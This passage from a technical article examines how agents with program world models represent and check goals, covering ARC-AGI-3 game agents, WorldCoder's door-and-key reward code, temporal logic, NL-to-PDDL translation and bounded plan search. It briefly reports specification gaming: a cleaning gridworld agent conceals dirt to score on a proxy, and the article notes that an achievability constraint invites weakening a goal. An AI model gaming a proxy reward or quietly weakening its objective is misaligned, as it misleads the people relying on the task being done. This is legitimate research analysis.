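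For ft09 the notes say that each symbol assigns a required colour to a cell, that there is no submit button, and that the reward comes when all cells have their required colours at once. As a formula, with $\hat{C}(\hat{s}')$ for the set of cells that the player can change in the resulting state $\hat{s}'$, this becomes

$$\hat{G}(\hat{s}') = 1 \iff \forall c \in \hat{C}(\hat{s}'):\ \mathrm{color}(c; \hat{s}') = \mathrm{required\_color}(c; \hat{s}').$$

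The Python version, slightly condensed, is:

```python
def reward(state, action, next_state):
    board = apply_click(state, action)
    return float(all(color(c, board) == required_color(c, board)
                     for c in answer_cells(board)))
```

The function ignores `next_state` and computes the board that results from the click. This fits the games, which don't show their winning frames, so the observed next state after a win would be the opening board of another level. The notes also include a guess that grey may be a neutral colour on levels with three colours. The code doesn't implement that guess, which can stay in the notes until there is evidence for it.

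OPINE-World keeps a predicate only while it agrees with every recorded reward, including the zeros. The software also bars the reward function from looking up stored opening boards, so the function cannot reproduce past rewards by recognising that a new level has begun. The agent's log from the game sp80 shows how a single zero can refute a goal. The agent had inferred that it should fill all the cups, but when it filled three at once, the reward was zero. It concluded in the log that filling the cups is not the winning condition, and noted that plenty of moves were left, so running out of time could not explain the zero.

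An agent can return to a slightly different form of a goal it has already refuted. Courtis and colleagues also ran a version of OPINE-World without the component that directs exploration towards poorly tested interactions. In the game cn04, this version kept fitting the same shapes together in new arrangements, all with zero reward. At step 928 it marked the approach as falsified in its notes, but at step 972 it had built the same kind of arrangement again. This version cleared four of the six levels, while the full system cleared all six.

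The planner in OPINE-World pursues rewards only after the agent has completed its first level, whereas Twin tests goal hypotheses from the start. This difference should matter most on the first level of each game, and Skoutnev and colleagues report how many actions each system took on each level. Over the first levels of the 25 games, Twin took 444 actions and OPINE-World took 744, with Twin taking fewer in 22 of the games. But two games account for more than half of the gap, and the systems used different language models, GPT-5.6 Sol for Twin and Claude Opus 4.8 for OPINE-World. The early goal hypotheses may have helped, but we can't tell from these totals how much of the gap is due to them rather than to the language models.

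### How often the first guess is right

Twin cleared 179 of the 183 levels. The first goal hypothesis it committed to was correct on 156 of those 179 (87.2%), and it found the goal by further search on the other 23.

The percentage covers only cleared levels, so it leaves out any level where the agent never found the goal. Twin got stuck on two levels and so never reached two more. Counting the two levels where it got stuck as wrong first guesses would lower the figure only to 86.2%, because there are so few of them. A less successful agent could look much better on this measure than it is.

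The figure also combines finding the goal of an unfamiliar game with the easier task of adapting a known goal to a new layout. Twin keeps its program and log from one level to the next, and the levels of a game share most of their mechanics. Only 25 of the 179 levels were the first in their game, so at least 131 of the 156 correct guesses came after Twin had completed a level of the same game and had a confirmed predicate to start from.

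Twin got stuck on two levels. On the sixth level of sp80, it spent 928 actions without finding the goal, even though its program predicted 92.3% of the game's frames exactly. OPINE-World completed the same level in 145 actions. On the fourth level of sc25, a hidden countdown made each hypothesis harder to test, and Twin's program was also less accurate, at 83.7%.

Skoutnev and colleagues also graded the predicate at every action. Before each move, the harness applied `goal_reached` to the predicted next frame and stored the answer:

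| | The level ended | The level continued |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate returned true | 138 | 508 |
| Predicate returned false | 41 | 10,870 |

The predicate was true for 77.1% of the wins, but only 21.4% of the moves for which it returned true ended a level. Some of these false positives may come from mispredicted frames rather than the predicate, but they can still end a search too early, because the planner stops at the first state where the predicate is true. In sp80, the predicate returned true exactly one button press before the win five times, so a plan that ended there would not have won. In tn36, it returned true 96 times and was right 7 times, once for each level.

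A predicate that checks only one frame cannot detect a win in the game bp35, because the next level loads as soon as the player touches the exit and no single frame distinguishes a win from an ordinary scene. After 65 false alarms, the language model gave the program a predicate that returns false on every frame. Twin completed the last six levels without a usable predicate.

### People and models that don't know the goal

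People are also often unsure what these games require. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked paid participants to think aloud while playing the public games. The analysis covers 144 successful runs by 64 people and, for comparison, 119 successful runs by language models in three published harnesses, one of them OPINE-World. The researchers counted each time a player's words or notes showed that the player had not yet worked out the level's goal, treating continuous remarks about the same question as one occasion.

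| | Successful runs | Occasions with an undetermined goal | Occasions with at least one candidate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 144 | 57 | 36 |
| Language models | 119 | 83 | 79 |

When the models were unsure, they had a candidate in mind in 95% of cases, compared with 63% for humans. In the game ar25, for example, a model wrote that the goal was unknown and considered aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template. People more often explored something unfamiliar without a hypothesis, which accounted for 40.6% of their information-gathering actions, compared with 10.7% of the models'.

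The counts don't show that models are unsure more often than people, because models write out their reasoning at length while people leave many thoughts unspoken, even when asked to talk. The counts also leave out unsuccessful runs, where a player is most likely to have misunderstood the goal.

### Why many predicates fit the same wins

If the agent can reach $N$ frames and its record shows whether each of $n$ of them is a goal, then $2^{N-n}$ different goal predicates agree with the record. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $n = 60$, that is $2^{940}$ predicates. Most of them are absurd, but the record alone does not rule them out.

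*Memento 3* (2026), which models the goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game as the set of states that complete a level, makes the same point about models in general. The record eliminates the models it contradicts and leaves the relative odds of the others as they were. For two predicates $g_1$ and $g_2$ that both fit the record $D$ of a deterministic game, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid D)}{P(g_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}.$$

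The choice between them therefore depends on what seemed likely beforehand. Some of these expectations come from familiar games. Liu and colleagues report that one model compared ft09 to the electronic puzzle Lights Out, and that a participant in another game picked out a green spot as the goal well before reaching it.

Another source is a preference for simple programs. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) repeatedly prompts a language model to replace special cases in its world model with shared rules. He reasons that many models fit a small number of observations and that the compact ones are more useful for planning. His system also checks that its planner can reach the end of every solved level inside the model, which rules out a predicate that works on the latest level but makes an earlier one impossible to finish. Preferring simple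 programs is a sensible way to choose what to try first, but it adds no evidence about the game.

To separate two predicates, the agent needs a situation in which they give different answers. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, found a clear case in the game ls20. The player has to get to a goal that opens only when a key, shown in the corner of the screen, matches a figure on the goal. Stepping on a white plus turns the key. On the first level one turn is enough. In one run, a language model stepped on the plus, saw a flash that signalled the match, and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal and completed the level. Here is what three possible rules predict for the first level:

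| When does the goal open? | Step on the plus once | Never step on it | Step on it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Level ends | Level ends | Level ends |
| After the player collects the plus | Level ends | Level continues | Level ends |
| While the key matches the figure | Level ends | Level continues | Level continues |

The model's successful route is the first of these experiments, and the only one where all three rules predict the same result. The model's explanation was wrong, and it corrected itself only later. Stepping on the plus again would have exposed the error at once, because the plus is still there and a second turn of the key undoes the match. In 9 of 18 human runs, the player turned the key again before entering the goal. Aioanei and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a motive, since players may return to the plus for other reasons.

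An agent that skips the extra test often gets the evidence anyway on the next level. The second level of ls20 needs three turns, so a rule that requires only one visit to the plus fails there. The third level also requires the right colour, so a rule that compares only orientation fails there. An agent that learns this late can lose a life. In three of the four model runs that Aioanei and colleagues examined, the agent did so by walking to the third level's goal with the wrong colour, whereas in all seven human recordings the player visited the colour tile first.

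Deliberate tests also use up moves and computing time. After Aioanei and colleagues fine-tuned a model, it checked its rules far more often, but under the same time limits it completed fewer levels of games it had not trained on.

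## Whether the condition says what was meant

A perfect world model does not help an agent whose goal predicate is true in the wrong situations. WorldCoder's printed prompts contain a small example. The mission is the one from the five-by-five level, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". One draft of the reward function, with a helper name in place of a longer expression, is:

```python
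def reward_func(state, action, next_state):
    done = agent_is_on_goal_square(next_state)
    if set(state) == set(next_state):
        reward = -0.1
    elif done:
        reward = 1.0
    else:
        reward = 0.0
    return reward, done
```

In a prompt, Tang and colleagues ask the language model to correct this draft, but the error to fix is the reward of -0.1, because the environment gave 0 for an action without effect. Like the goal predicate shown earlier for this level, the code doesn't check the key or the door. No record will reveal that omission, since MiniGrid also ends the task when the agent reaches the green square.

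Suppose the level starts with the door open. The agent turns left, moves forward twice, turns right and moves forward once. The key is still on the floor and the agent has opened nothing, but the function returns a reward of 1 with the flag set.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why someone gave the instruction. The shortcut is fine if they just want the agent on the green square, but not if they want to see whether it can use keys. The code fits only the first purpose, although the instruction could be given for either.

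### Facts missing from the final state

Requiring more of the final state does not repair the predicate, even if we require the agent to be on the square and holding the key, with the door open. The seven-action plan for the locked door ends in such a state. But if the door is open from the start, the agent can pick up the key and carry it through the doorway to the square without using it. Both runs end with the agent at (3, 3), facing down, with the yellow key in hand and the door open. The final states are identical, so any function of the final state returns the same value for both. The instruction concerns how the door came to be open, which the state does not record.

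A state can also lack a variable for something that is true right now. The AlfWorld goal "put a hot egg in fridge" can require a hot egg only because eggs have an `ishot` field. Without that field, the closest available condition would also accept a cold egg.

An agent can exploit such a gap. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes an agent that scored well on a proxy for cleaning by concealing dirt. A constraint on training stopped the concealment, but the retrained agent left two of the four units of dirt uncleaned. The result comes from a single fixed layout, so it doesn't show how often concealment happens.

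Side effects are a problem even when the state has all the variables. A goal in classical planning is a list of facts $g$, and Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, give the usual definition of its goal states:

$$S_g = \{s \in S : g \subseteq s\}.$$

Any state that contains the listed facts is a goal state, whatever else is true in it. If a world has ten independent facts and the goal lists three, the goal accepts $2^7 = 128$ different states. The briefcase goal in PDDL's manual keeps the paycheck at home only because its third fact requires it. Without that fact, a plan that takes the paycheck to the office would pass. The writer of a goal therefore has to anticipate what a plan might disturb, since a search for the shortest plan doesn't favor plans that leave other things unchanged.

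### Conditions on the whole course of events

"Use the key, then get to the goal" is a trajectory condition, as is "never touch the wall". Temporal logic expresses such conditions by adding operators for time to ordinary logic:

- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("finally") means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later moment.
- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("globally") means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later moment.
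- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds at some moment and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before that.

"Never touch the wall" becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{wall}$. WorldCoder's draft corresponds to $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$, whereas the literal instruction is

$$\mathbf{F}(\mathit{unlock} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{goal}),$$

where $\mathit{unlock}$ is true at the moment the key opens the door. Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds time limits and numerical comparisons, so that $\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\mathit{goal}$ requires the agent to arrive within 30 steps.

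These formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) gives the example of a service robot whose user accepts a run in which it picks up an object and then delivers it, but rejects a run in which both happen in the same step. The natural formula $\mathbf{F}(\mathit{pickup} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{deliver})$ accepts both runs, because $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or later". The formula $\mathbf{F}(\mathit{pickup} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{deliver})$ excludes the second run by adding the operator $\mathbf{X}$, which means "at the next step".

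A planner that only tests states can still handle such conditions if the program gives it a memory. For the key and the door, one extra true-or-false variable is enough:

```python
def update_memory(used_key, state, action, next_state):
    unlocked_now = (action == "toggle"
                    and door(state).state == "locked"
                    and door(next_state).state == "open")
    return used_key or unlocked_now

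def goal_reached(state, used_key):
    return used_key and agent_is_on_goal_square(state)
```

The planner now searches over pairs of a state and a memory value, and the trajectory condition becomes an ordinary predicate on those pairs. The memory is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that changes state when certain events occur. If the automaton also gives a reward for each change, it is a reward machine. Adding memory makes the search larger, since $N$ world states and $m$ memory states make up to $N \times m$ pairs.

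Short phrases can need surprisingly large automata. *CEDAR* (2026) reports learning automata for Minecraft behavior from counterexamples that a person supplied. "Stay in windswept forest" needed two states and four counterexamples, while "sleep at night" needed nine states and eight counterexamples.

The stricter predicate causes a new problem in the level where the door is already open, because no action there can unlock it. The goal is therefore unreachable, which violates WorldCoder's optimism constraint. WorldCoder would then prompt the language model to change the code until the mission can be achieved, and the easiest change would be to drop the requirement about the key. Requiring an agent to always find its goal achievable thus encourages weakening the goal when the instruction cannot be carried out literally.

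### Partial credit

A program can contain the right conditions and still prefer the wrong outcome, if it scores them separately and takes an average. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, use a language model to turn goals for physics simulations into reward programs. The programs test for events, such as a collision or a rebound, and for their order. In one printed example, the user wants the 9-ball in the lower left pocket, with no contact with a cushion on the way. The program for this goal has five clauses:

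1. The cue ball curves around the black ball.
2. After that, the cue ball hits the 9-ball.
3. There is no rebound from a cushion.
4. The 9-ball goes into the lower left pocket.
5. The cue ball ends near a specified point on the table.

Only the third and fourth come from the instruction. The others describe one way of playing the shot and a convenient place for the cue ball to stop.

The program returns a true-or-false result, which requires all five clauses, and a score from 0 to 1, which is the average over the clauses. A clause about position can earn part of its share when the ball comes close. Here is how two possible shots would score:

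| Shot | Clauses satisfied | Score | Follows the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves around the black ball, pots the 9-ball off a cushion, stops at the specified point | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.8 | No |
| Pots the 9-ball directly without a cushion, stops far from the specified point | 3, 4 | about 0.4 | Yes |

The shot that breaks the user's only prohibition scores twice as high as the shot that does everything the user asked. Even if the direct shot stopped at exactly the right point, it would score only 0.6.

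Partial credit helps the search. Memery and Subr tested ten goals on 100 pool tables, using hand-written code to decide whether each shot had succeeded. Searching with the averaged score succeeded more often than searching with a reward of 0 or 1, however many simulated shots were allowed. A perfect score still requires every clause to hold, so the average does the most harm when the search ends without a perfect shot and the agent plays the highest-scoring one it found. WorldCoder uses a safer arrangement in AlfWorld, where the text-overlap score guides the search and a separate condition decides what counts as success.

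### Measuring translation from language to formal goals

Several benchmarks measure how often a language model's translation of a planning task keeps the meaning of the original description. Zuo and colleagues built Planetarium from 145,918 text descriptions, each paired with a correct PDDL problem, in three well-known planning domains. They count a translation as parseable if it is valid PDDL, solvable if some plan reaches its goal, and correct if it represents the same planning problem as the reference.

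Testing for the third is difficult because different lists of facts can describe the same goal. Suppose there are three blocks, and the goal is A on B and B on C. Adding "C is on the table" changes nothing, because C can't be anywhere else. With a fourth block, C could be standing on that block, so the extra fact would change the goal. Zuo and colleagues therefore first add every fact that holds in every reachable goal state. Then they turn both problems into graphs of objects and facts, and check whether some renaming of the objects makes the graphs identical.

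With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 96.1% of the translations parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Solvability is the same kind of test as WorldCoder's optimism constraint, and most of the wrong translations passed it. Many of the errors came from adding object types that the domain file did not use, rather than from misunderstandings, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions.

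More checks help, though a large gap remains. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a translation only if it parsed, fitted the domain, had a plan that the validator VAL approved, and satisfied a language model acting as critic. The model that wrote the translations, GPT-4.1 mini, had up to three attempts. For 60 Planetarium problems, with one worked example in the prompt, their percentages correspond to these counts:

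| | Same meaning as the reference | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 23 | 12 |
| Failed at least one check | 2 | 23 |

About a third of the accepted translations described a different problem. VAL could not catch these because it checks the plan against the translated problem, not the original sentence. Only the critic compares the two, and it was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 outputs by hand and agreed with the critic on 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. In another set of domains, the repair loop reduced the share of exact matches with the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%, apparently by changing translations that were already right. Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern with the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

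These figures cover whole problem files, including the list of objects and the initial state. An agent with a program world model normally gets its initial state from observation and has to translate only the goal, which is easier. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested goal translation alone, using 90 goals that employees of a game-testing company had written in everyday language. Six models from 2025 were right 92% to 96% of the time.

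Half of those goals could not be expressed in the given model, usually because a needed variable was missing, and the right answer was to say so. Balyo and colleagues found that the six language models instead wrote a formal goal in 18 of 270 such cases, or about 7%, even though the prompt listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. An earlier prompt without that guidance had produced many more of these errors. In nine other cases, a language model refused a goal that it could have expressed. WorldCoder's prompts always ask for a reward function and never allow the answer that the state lacks the necessary variables.

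Another way to test a translation is to carry out its plan. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark that runs the resulting plan in a matching environment. This can expose a wrong goal if the environment has its own correct test for success. An agent following a new instruction often has no such test.

### Reading a goal to check it

A person could read the code to look for wrong goals that automatic checks miss. Tang and colleagues count this as an advantage of their approach, since "programming languages are designed to be human-interpretable". Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, collected single-player games that people had invented and wrote the games' goals as programs, including requirements about the order of events. This shows that programs can express many of the goals people have, but not that a reader will notice what is wrong with a goal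 written this way.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could tell if a specification guaranteed a win in a game of capture the flag. The 62 participants were adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each saw a small map of the game and a specification in signal temporal logic, which was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan that loses. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%.

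Most of the errors were the dangerous kind, in which participants approved a specification that allowed a loss. They did well on valid specifications. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. People with more experience of formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable and found that none had tested this on people.

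In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance by having people construct example runs before answering. Participants had to supply three winning runs that satisfied a specification to call it valid, but only one losing run to call it invalid. This time there were only two answers to choose from, so guessing would give 50%. Participants who only read the specification scored 62%, those who built examples scored 66%, and those who also got feedback on their examples scored 67%. The differences were not significant, and building examples took about twice as long.

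This is partly because one losing run proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning runs don't prove that it is valid, since the remaining runs could still lose. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that satisfied it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that constructing examples may draw people's attention to a few of the possibilities when the question is about all of them.

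Both experiments used formulas that are harder to read than a three-line Python predicate and required participants to consider every possible plan. People do better with narrower questions. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that participants without training in logic could match temporal-logic queries to descriptions of behavior and use them to ask about an agent. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which people judged whether one particular run satisfied a formula. They found higher accuracy, though those participants already knew the logic and had fewer answers to choose from.

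One way to check whether a condition says what was meant is to show people specific runs and ask whether each one is acceptable. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples from a formula so that its writer can see where it differs from what they meant. The paper reports that the tool was useful even for people with a background in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* describes a method that doesn't require users to read formulas. They label runs as acceptable or not and, when they can, answer questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it. If each label could eliminate half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels would be enough to choose among a million.

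In the key-and-door example, one label would be enough. The run through the open door satisfies $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$ but not $\mathbf{F}(\mathit{unlock} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{goal})$, so the user's label for that run shows which formula they meant. The program world model can produce the run without anyone acting in the environment. The method depends on the right formula being among the candidates and on the labels being correct. *CEDAR* warns that a mistaken counterexample can cause its system to learn the wrong condition, and in its experiments all the feedback came from one of the researchers.

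### When the model's variables change

A correct predicate can also become wrong when the agent rewrites its world model. In their general account, Tang and colleagues give each door two Boolean fields, one for whether it is open and one for whether it is locked, but their printed levels use a single field, `state`. Suppose a program switches from the single field to the pair, while the goal predicate still tests `door.state == "open"`. The predicate will now cause an error, which is easy to notice. If the code treats a missing field as empty, the predicate instead returns false for every door and the goal becomes unreachable. The change is hardest to notice when the field keeps its name but changes meaning, for instance if `state` now describes only the lock and "open" means unlocked. The predicate then still runs, but it accepts closed doors that are unlocked.

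Peter de Blanc described the general problem in 2011, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its list of what exists and what states those things can be in. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal defined in the old one may have no definite meaning in the new one. De Blanc proposed to translate the goal by finding a correspondence between the two models. In the simplest, deterministic case, we need a function $h$ that maps each new state to an old one, and the translated predicate is

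$$g_{\text{new}}(s) = g_{\text{old}}(h(s)).$$

A good $h$ should respect the effects of actions. Acting in the new model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then acting in the old model:

$$h(T_{\text{new}}(s, a)) = T_{\text{old}}(h(s), a).$$

For the door, most of the correspondence is obvious:

| Open? | Locked? | Old value of `state` |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "open" |
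| No | No | "closed" |
| No | Yes | "locked" |
| Yes | Yes | none |

The last row describes a door that is open with its bolt out. The old model could not represent this state, so the old goal doesn't determine whether it counts. Matching the effects of actions may settle the question, for example if agents can walk through this door like any other open door. But that answer would be wrong for someone who wanted the door open so that it could be closed later.

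Requiring effects to match can also leave more than one possible translation. If a world has two rooms that behave identically, a translation that swaps them fits the equation as well as one that does not. A goal of being in the left room could then become a goal of being in the right one.

OPINE-World faces this problem routinely, because it writes its own code for extracting objects from the picture and keeps revising it. Courtis and colleagues look for missing variables by grouping past results by object type, action and context, and measuring how mixed each group is. Suppose the agent has toggled a door eight times, and it opened four times. In a deterministic world, something must differ between the times it opened and the times it didn't. After adding one to each count to allow for small samples, the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the result is, is 1, its maximum. If the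 door opened every time the agent was holding the key and never otherwise, splitting the cases by whether it held the key lowers the entropy to 0.65 in each half, so the distinction is worth adding to the state.

The goal survives such changes because a language model can write a new predicate from OPINE-World's notes, using the new variables. The agent's log stores the original pictures, so the revised code can extract the new variables from old observations. The new predicate has to reproduce all the recorded rewards, which would catch one that now returns false everywhere, once the log contains a success. But if no open door with its bolt out had appeared in the log, two predicates that disagree about that door would both pass. The notes might not settle which is right if they contain only "open the door".

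## Checking a plan in the model before acting

Once an agent has a goal predicate, it can test a plan by running the plan in its program. It starts from the current state, applies the transition function to one action after another, and keeps the resulting states:

```python
from copy import deepcopy

def run(state, plan):
    states = [state]
    for action in plan:
        state = transition(deepcopy(state), action)
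        states.append(state)
    return states
```

The plan passes if `goal_reached` returns true on the last state. One run is enough because these programs are deterministic. Tang and colleagues therefore dropped the random continuations that tree search normally simulates to estimate how promising a state is, and used the computation to try more plans.

The copying matters because the planner tries many actions from the same state. An early WorldCoder draft makes a full copy before changing anything. The final program from the UnlockPickup run copies only the list of objects, so the old and new lists contain the same agent object. Turning the agent in one simulated future would then turn it in all the others. It is safer for the planner to make the full copy itself, as `run` does.

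To find a plan, the agent can use breadth-first search, as Twin does, and try shorter plans before longer ones:

```python
from collections import deque

def find_plan(start, max_depth, max_states):
    queue = deque([(start, [])])
    seen = {frozenset(start)}
    cut_off = False
    while queue:
        state, plan = queue.popleft()
        if goal_reached(state):
            return "found", plan
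        if len(plan) == max_depth or len(seen) >= max_states:
            cut_off = True
            continue
        for action in ACTIONS:
            new = transition(deepcopy(state), action)
            if frozenset(new) not in seen:
                seen.add(frozenset(new))
                queue.append((new, plan + [action]))
    if cut_off:
        return "limit reached", None
    return "unreachable in the model", None
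```

The function returns a shortest plan that reaches the goal in the model. The set `seen` avoids most of the computation by letting the search skip states it has already reached. With seven actions there are 823,543 sequences of length seven, but many lead to the same states, since turning left and then right changes nothing. Skipping repeated states is safe only if the state includes everything that affects the future. In the ARC-AGI-3 game tn36, two situations can look identical on the screen but differ in a hidden variable. When Skoutnev and colleagues searched the real game and treated identical frames as the same state, the search missed solutions on three levels.

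### The door-and-key level by hand

In the five-by-five level, the locked door is at (2, 2) and the goal square at (3, 3). With correct rules, the search returns the seven-action plan:

| Action | Agent at | Facing | Carrying | Door | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1, 2) | down | nothing | locked | no |
| pick up | (1, 2) | down | yellow key | locked | no |
| turn left | (1, 2) | right | yellow key | locked | no |
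| toggle | (1, 2) | right | yellow key | open | no |
| move forward | (2, 2) | right | yellow key | open | no |
| move forward | (3, 2) | right | yellow key | open | no |
| turn right | (3, 2) | down | yellow key | open | no |
| move forward | (3, 3) | down | yellow key | open | yes |

Now suppose that the program lacks one rule, that a locked door stops the agent, and is otherwise correct. One of WorldCoder's drafts in the UnlockPickup run had this gap. The search then returns a different plan:

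| Action | Agent at | Facing | Carrying | Door | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1, 2) | down | nothing | locked | no |
| turn left | (1, 2) | right | nothing | locked | no |
| move forward | (2, 2) | right | nothing | locked | no |
| move forward | (3, 2) | right | nothing | locked | no |
| turn right | (3, 2) | down | nothing | locked | no |
| move forward | (3, 3) | down | nothing | locked | yes |

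The seven-action plan also passes in the faulty program, but the search stops at five actions. This is a general weakness of looking for the shortest plan. A missing obstacle often creates a shortcut, and the planner takes it whenever it is shorter than every route that really works.

Under the correct rules, the five-action plan leaves the agent in the state where it began. The agent turns to face the door, twice fails to move, turns back to face the key, and fails to move again because the key is in the way.

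### Three questions for the same code

The two functions can answer three different questions about a goal:

- Does this plan reach the goal? Evaluate `goal_reached(run(s0, plan)[-1])`.
- Does a forbidden condition hold anywhere along the way? Evaluate `any(forbidden(s) for s in run(s0, plan))`.
- Does any plan reach the goal? Call `find_plan`.

Checking a given plan takes by far the least computation, since a plan of seven actions needs seven predictions. The plan can come from any source. In *GAVEL* (2026), a system for household tasks, a language model proposes a sequence of actions, such as grasping and opening, for each part of a task, and a symbolic world model validates the sequence and tries to repair it. If the repair fails, the language model receives a description of the failure and tries again, up to a fixed number of calls. Rodionov's agent can also test plans from the current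 state, the beginning of a level, or the middle of an earlier attempt.

A description of the failure is more useful than a bare "false". Since WorldCoder's programs keep running after an impossible action, checking the final state doesn't show which action failed. Comparing consecutive states in the list that `run` returns would show that the five-action plan first fails at its second action, when the agent stays at (1, 2).

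A check for forbidden conditions has to examine every state, not just the last one. A useful condition for the door-and-key level is that the agent must never be on the same square as a locked door. The five-action plan violates this condition after the second action, even in the faulty program, so the check would reject a plan that the goal predicate accepts. But someone has to think of the condition, and it contains much the same knowledge as the missing rule. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans in a simulated kitchen, also checks each plan step by step, which can detect failures that conventional metrics miss. It reports immediate and latent failures separately.

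If a plan violates a condition, the agent needs another plan, so it is better to build the condition into the search. With an added line that skips forbidden states, `find_plan` returns the shortest plan that avoids them, which in the faulty program would be the seven-action plan.

Checking every state can still miss what happens during an action. Rodionov's program predicts the frame after the game has settled. If a piece slides along a wall and comes to rest away from it, no predicted frame shows the contact, and the plan would pass a check for "never touch the wall".

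### Searching within a limit

Skoutnev and colleagues express the question of whether any plan reaches the goal as a formula with an explicit limit. With $\hat{T}(s, \pi)$ for the state that the program predicts after the whole plan $\pi$, their formula is equivalent to

$$
\mathrm{reach}_H(s) \iff \text{some plan } \pi = (a_1, \dots, a_k) \text{ with } 0 \le k \le H \text{ gives } \hat{R}(\hat{T}(s, \pi)) = 1.
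$$

Here $s$ is the state from which the agent plans, and $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the actions in the plan. $\hat{T}$ is the program's transition function, applied to one action after another. $\hat{R}$ is Twin's goal predicate `goal_reached`, which returns 1 for true and 0 for false, whereas in WorldCoder it is a reward function. $H$ is the horizon, the largest number of actions the planner may use. The formula means that, according to the program, some sequence of at most $H$ actions leads from $s$ to a state that satisfies the predicate.

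Since $k$ can be 0, an empty plan counts if the predicate is already true. This is sensible when the agent has reached its goal, but a predicate that becomes true too early can also produce an empty plan. This happened with some of Twin's final programs when Skoutnev and colleagues tested them on positions just before a win.

Twin's ordinary planning search stops at 8 actions or 20,000 states, whereas WorldCoder's optimism constraint has no such horizon. Any plan Twin's search returns satisfies the goal formula. If it returns `None`, Skoutnev and colleagues conclude only that it found no plan with the current program and budget.

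The door-and-key level is just within this horizon. If the goal were two squares further away in a straight line, the shortest plan would have nine actions, and a search limited to eight would find nothing, even though nothing was wrong with the rules, the predicate or the level. The limit on states can end the search even sooner. If every action sequence led to a new state, there would be 65,536 states at depth eight with four available actions, and about 1.7 million with six.

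Skoutnev and colleagues also measured how often a search misses a solution that exists. They ran the same breadth-first search in the real game engine, where the rules are correct by definition, on 174 levels that Twin had completed. When the search started six actions before Twin's win and could examine up to 20,000 states, it found a solution on 159 levels. When it started from the beginning of each level, with up to 200,000 states and a horizon two actions longer than Twin's solution, it found one on only 61. It found none on the other 113, although Twin's solution was within its horizon. Most of these failures came from limits on states or time, and some from treating identical frames as the same state.

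Using Twin's learned programs instead of the real engine, the search starting six actions before the win found a plan on 107 levels. On 57 levels, it found a plan in the engine but not in the program. Failure to find a plan can therefore also mean that the program or its goal predicate is wrong, and the agent can't tell from the result alone which explanation applies.

More computation can help, but a planner that uses the structure of the game can do much better. Twin's final program for ft09, the game of coloured tiles, includes a function, `plan_to_goal`, that works out the clicks directly. For each ordinary tile, it counts the clicks needed to reach the required colour. Some tiles also change their neighbours, and on two-colour boards the function tries every combination of clicks on those tiles, then calculates the clicks for the rest. Twin used between 13 and 21 actions on each of the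 last four levels, well beyond a horizon of eight. In *Schema* (2026), another system for ARC-AGI-3, the agent chooses both the search procedure and the target, which can be the end of the level, a point on the way, or a situation that tests a rule it is unsure about. If the search finds nothing within its budget, the agent can refine it or investigate the game further.

### When "no plan" is a proof

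A search can show that a goal is unreachable in the model if it runs out of new states before it reaches a limit. For example, in the early WorldCoder draft where only the two turns have any effect, the agent can reach only four states from the starting position, one for each direction it can face. None satisfies the goal predicate, so `find_plan` returns "unreachable in the model". This result rules out plans of any length in that program, but not in the actual environment, where seven actions are enough to reach the goal.

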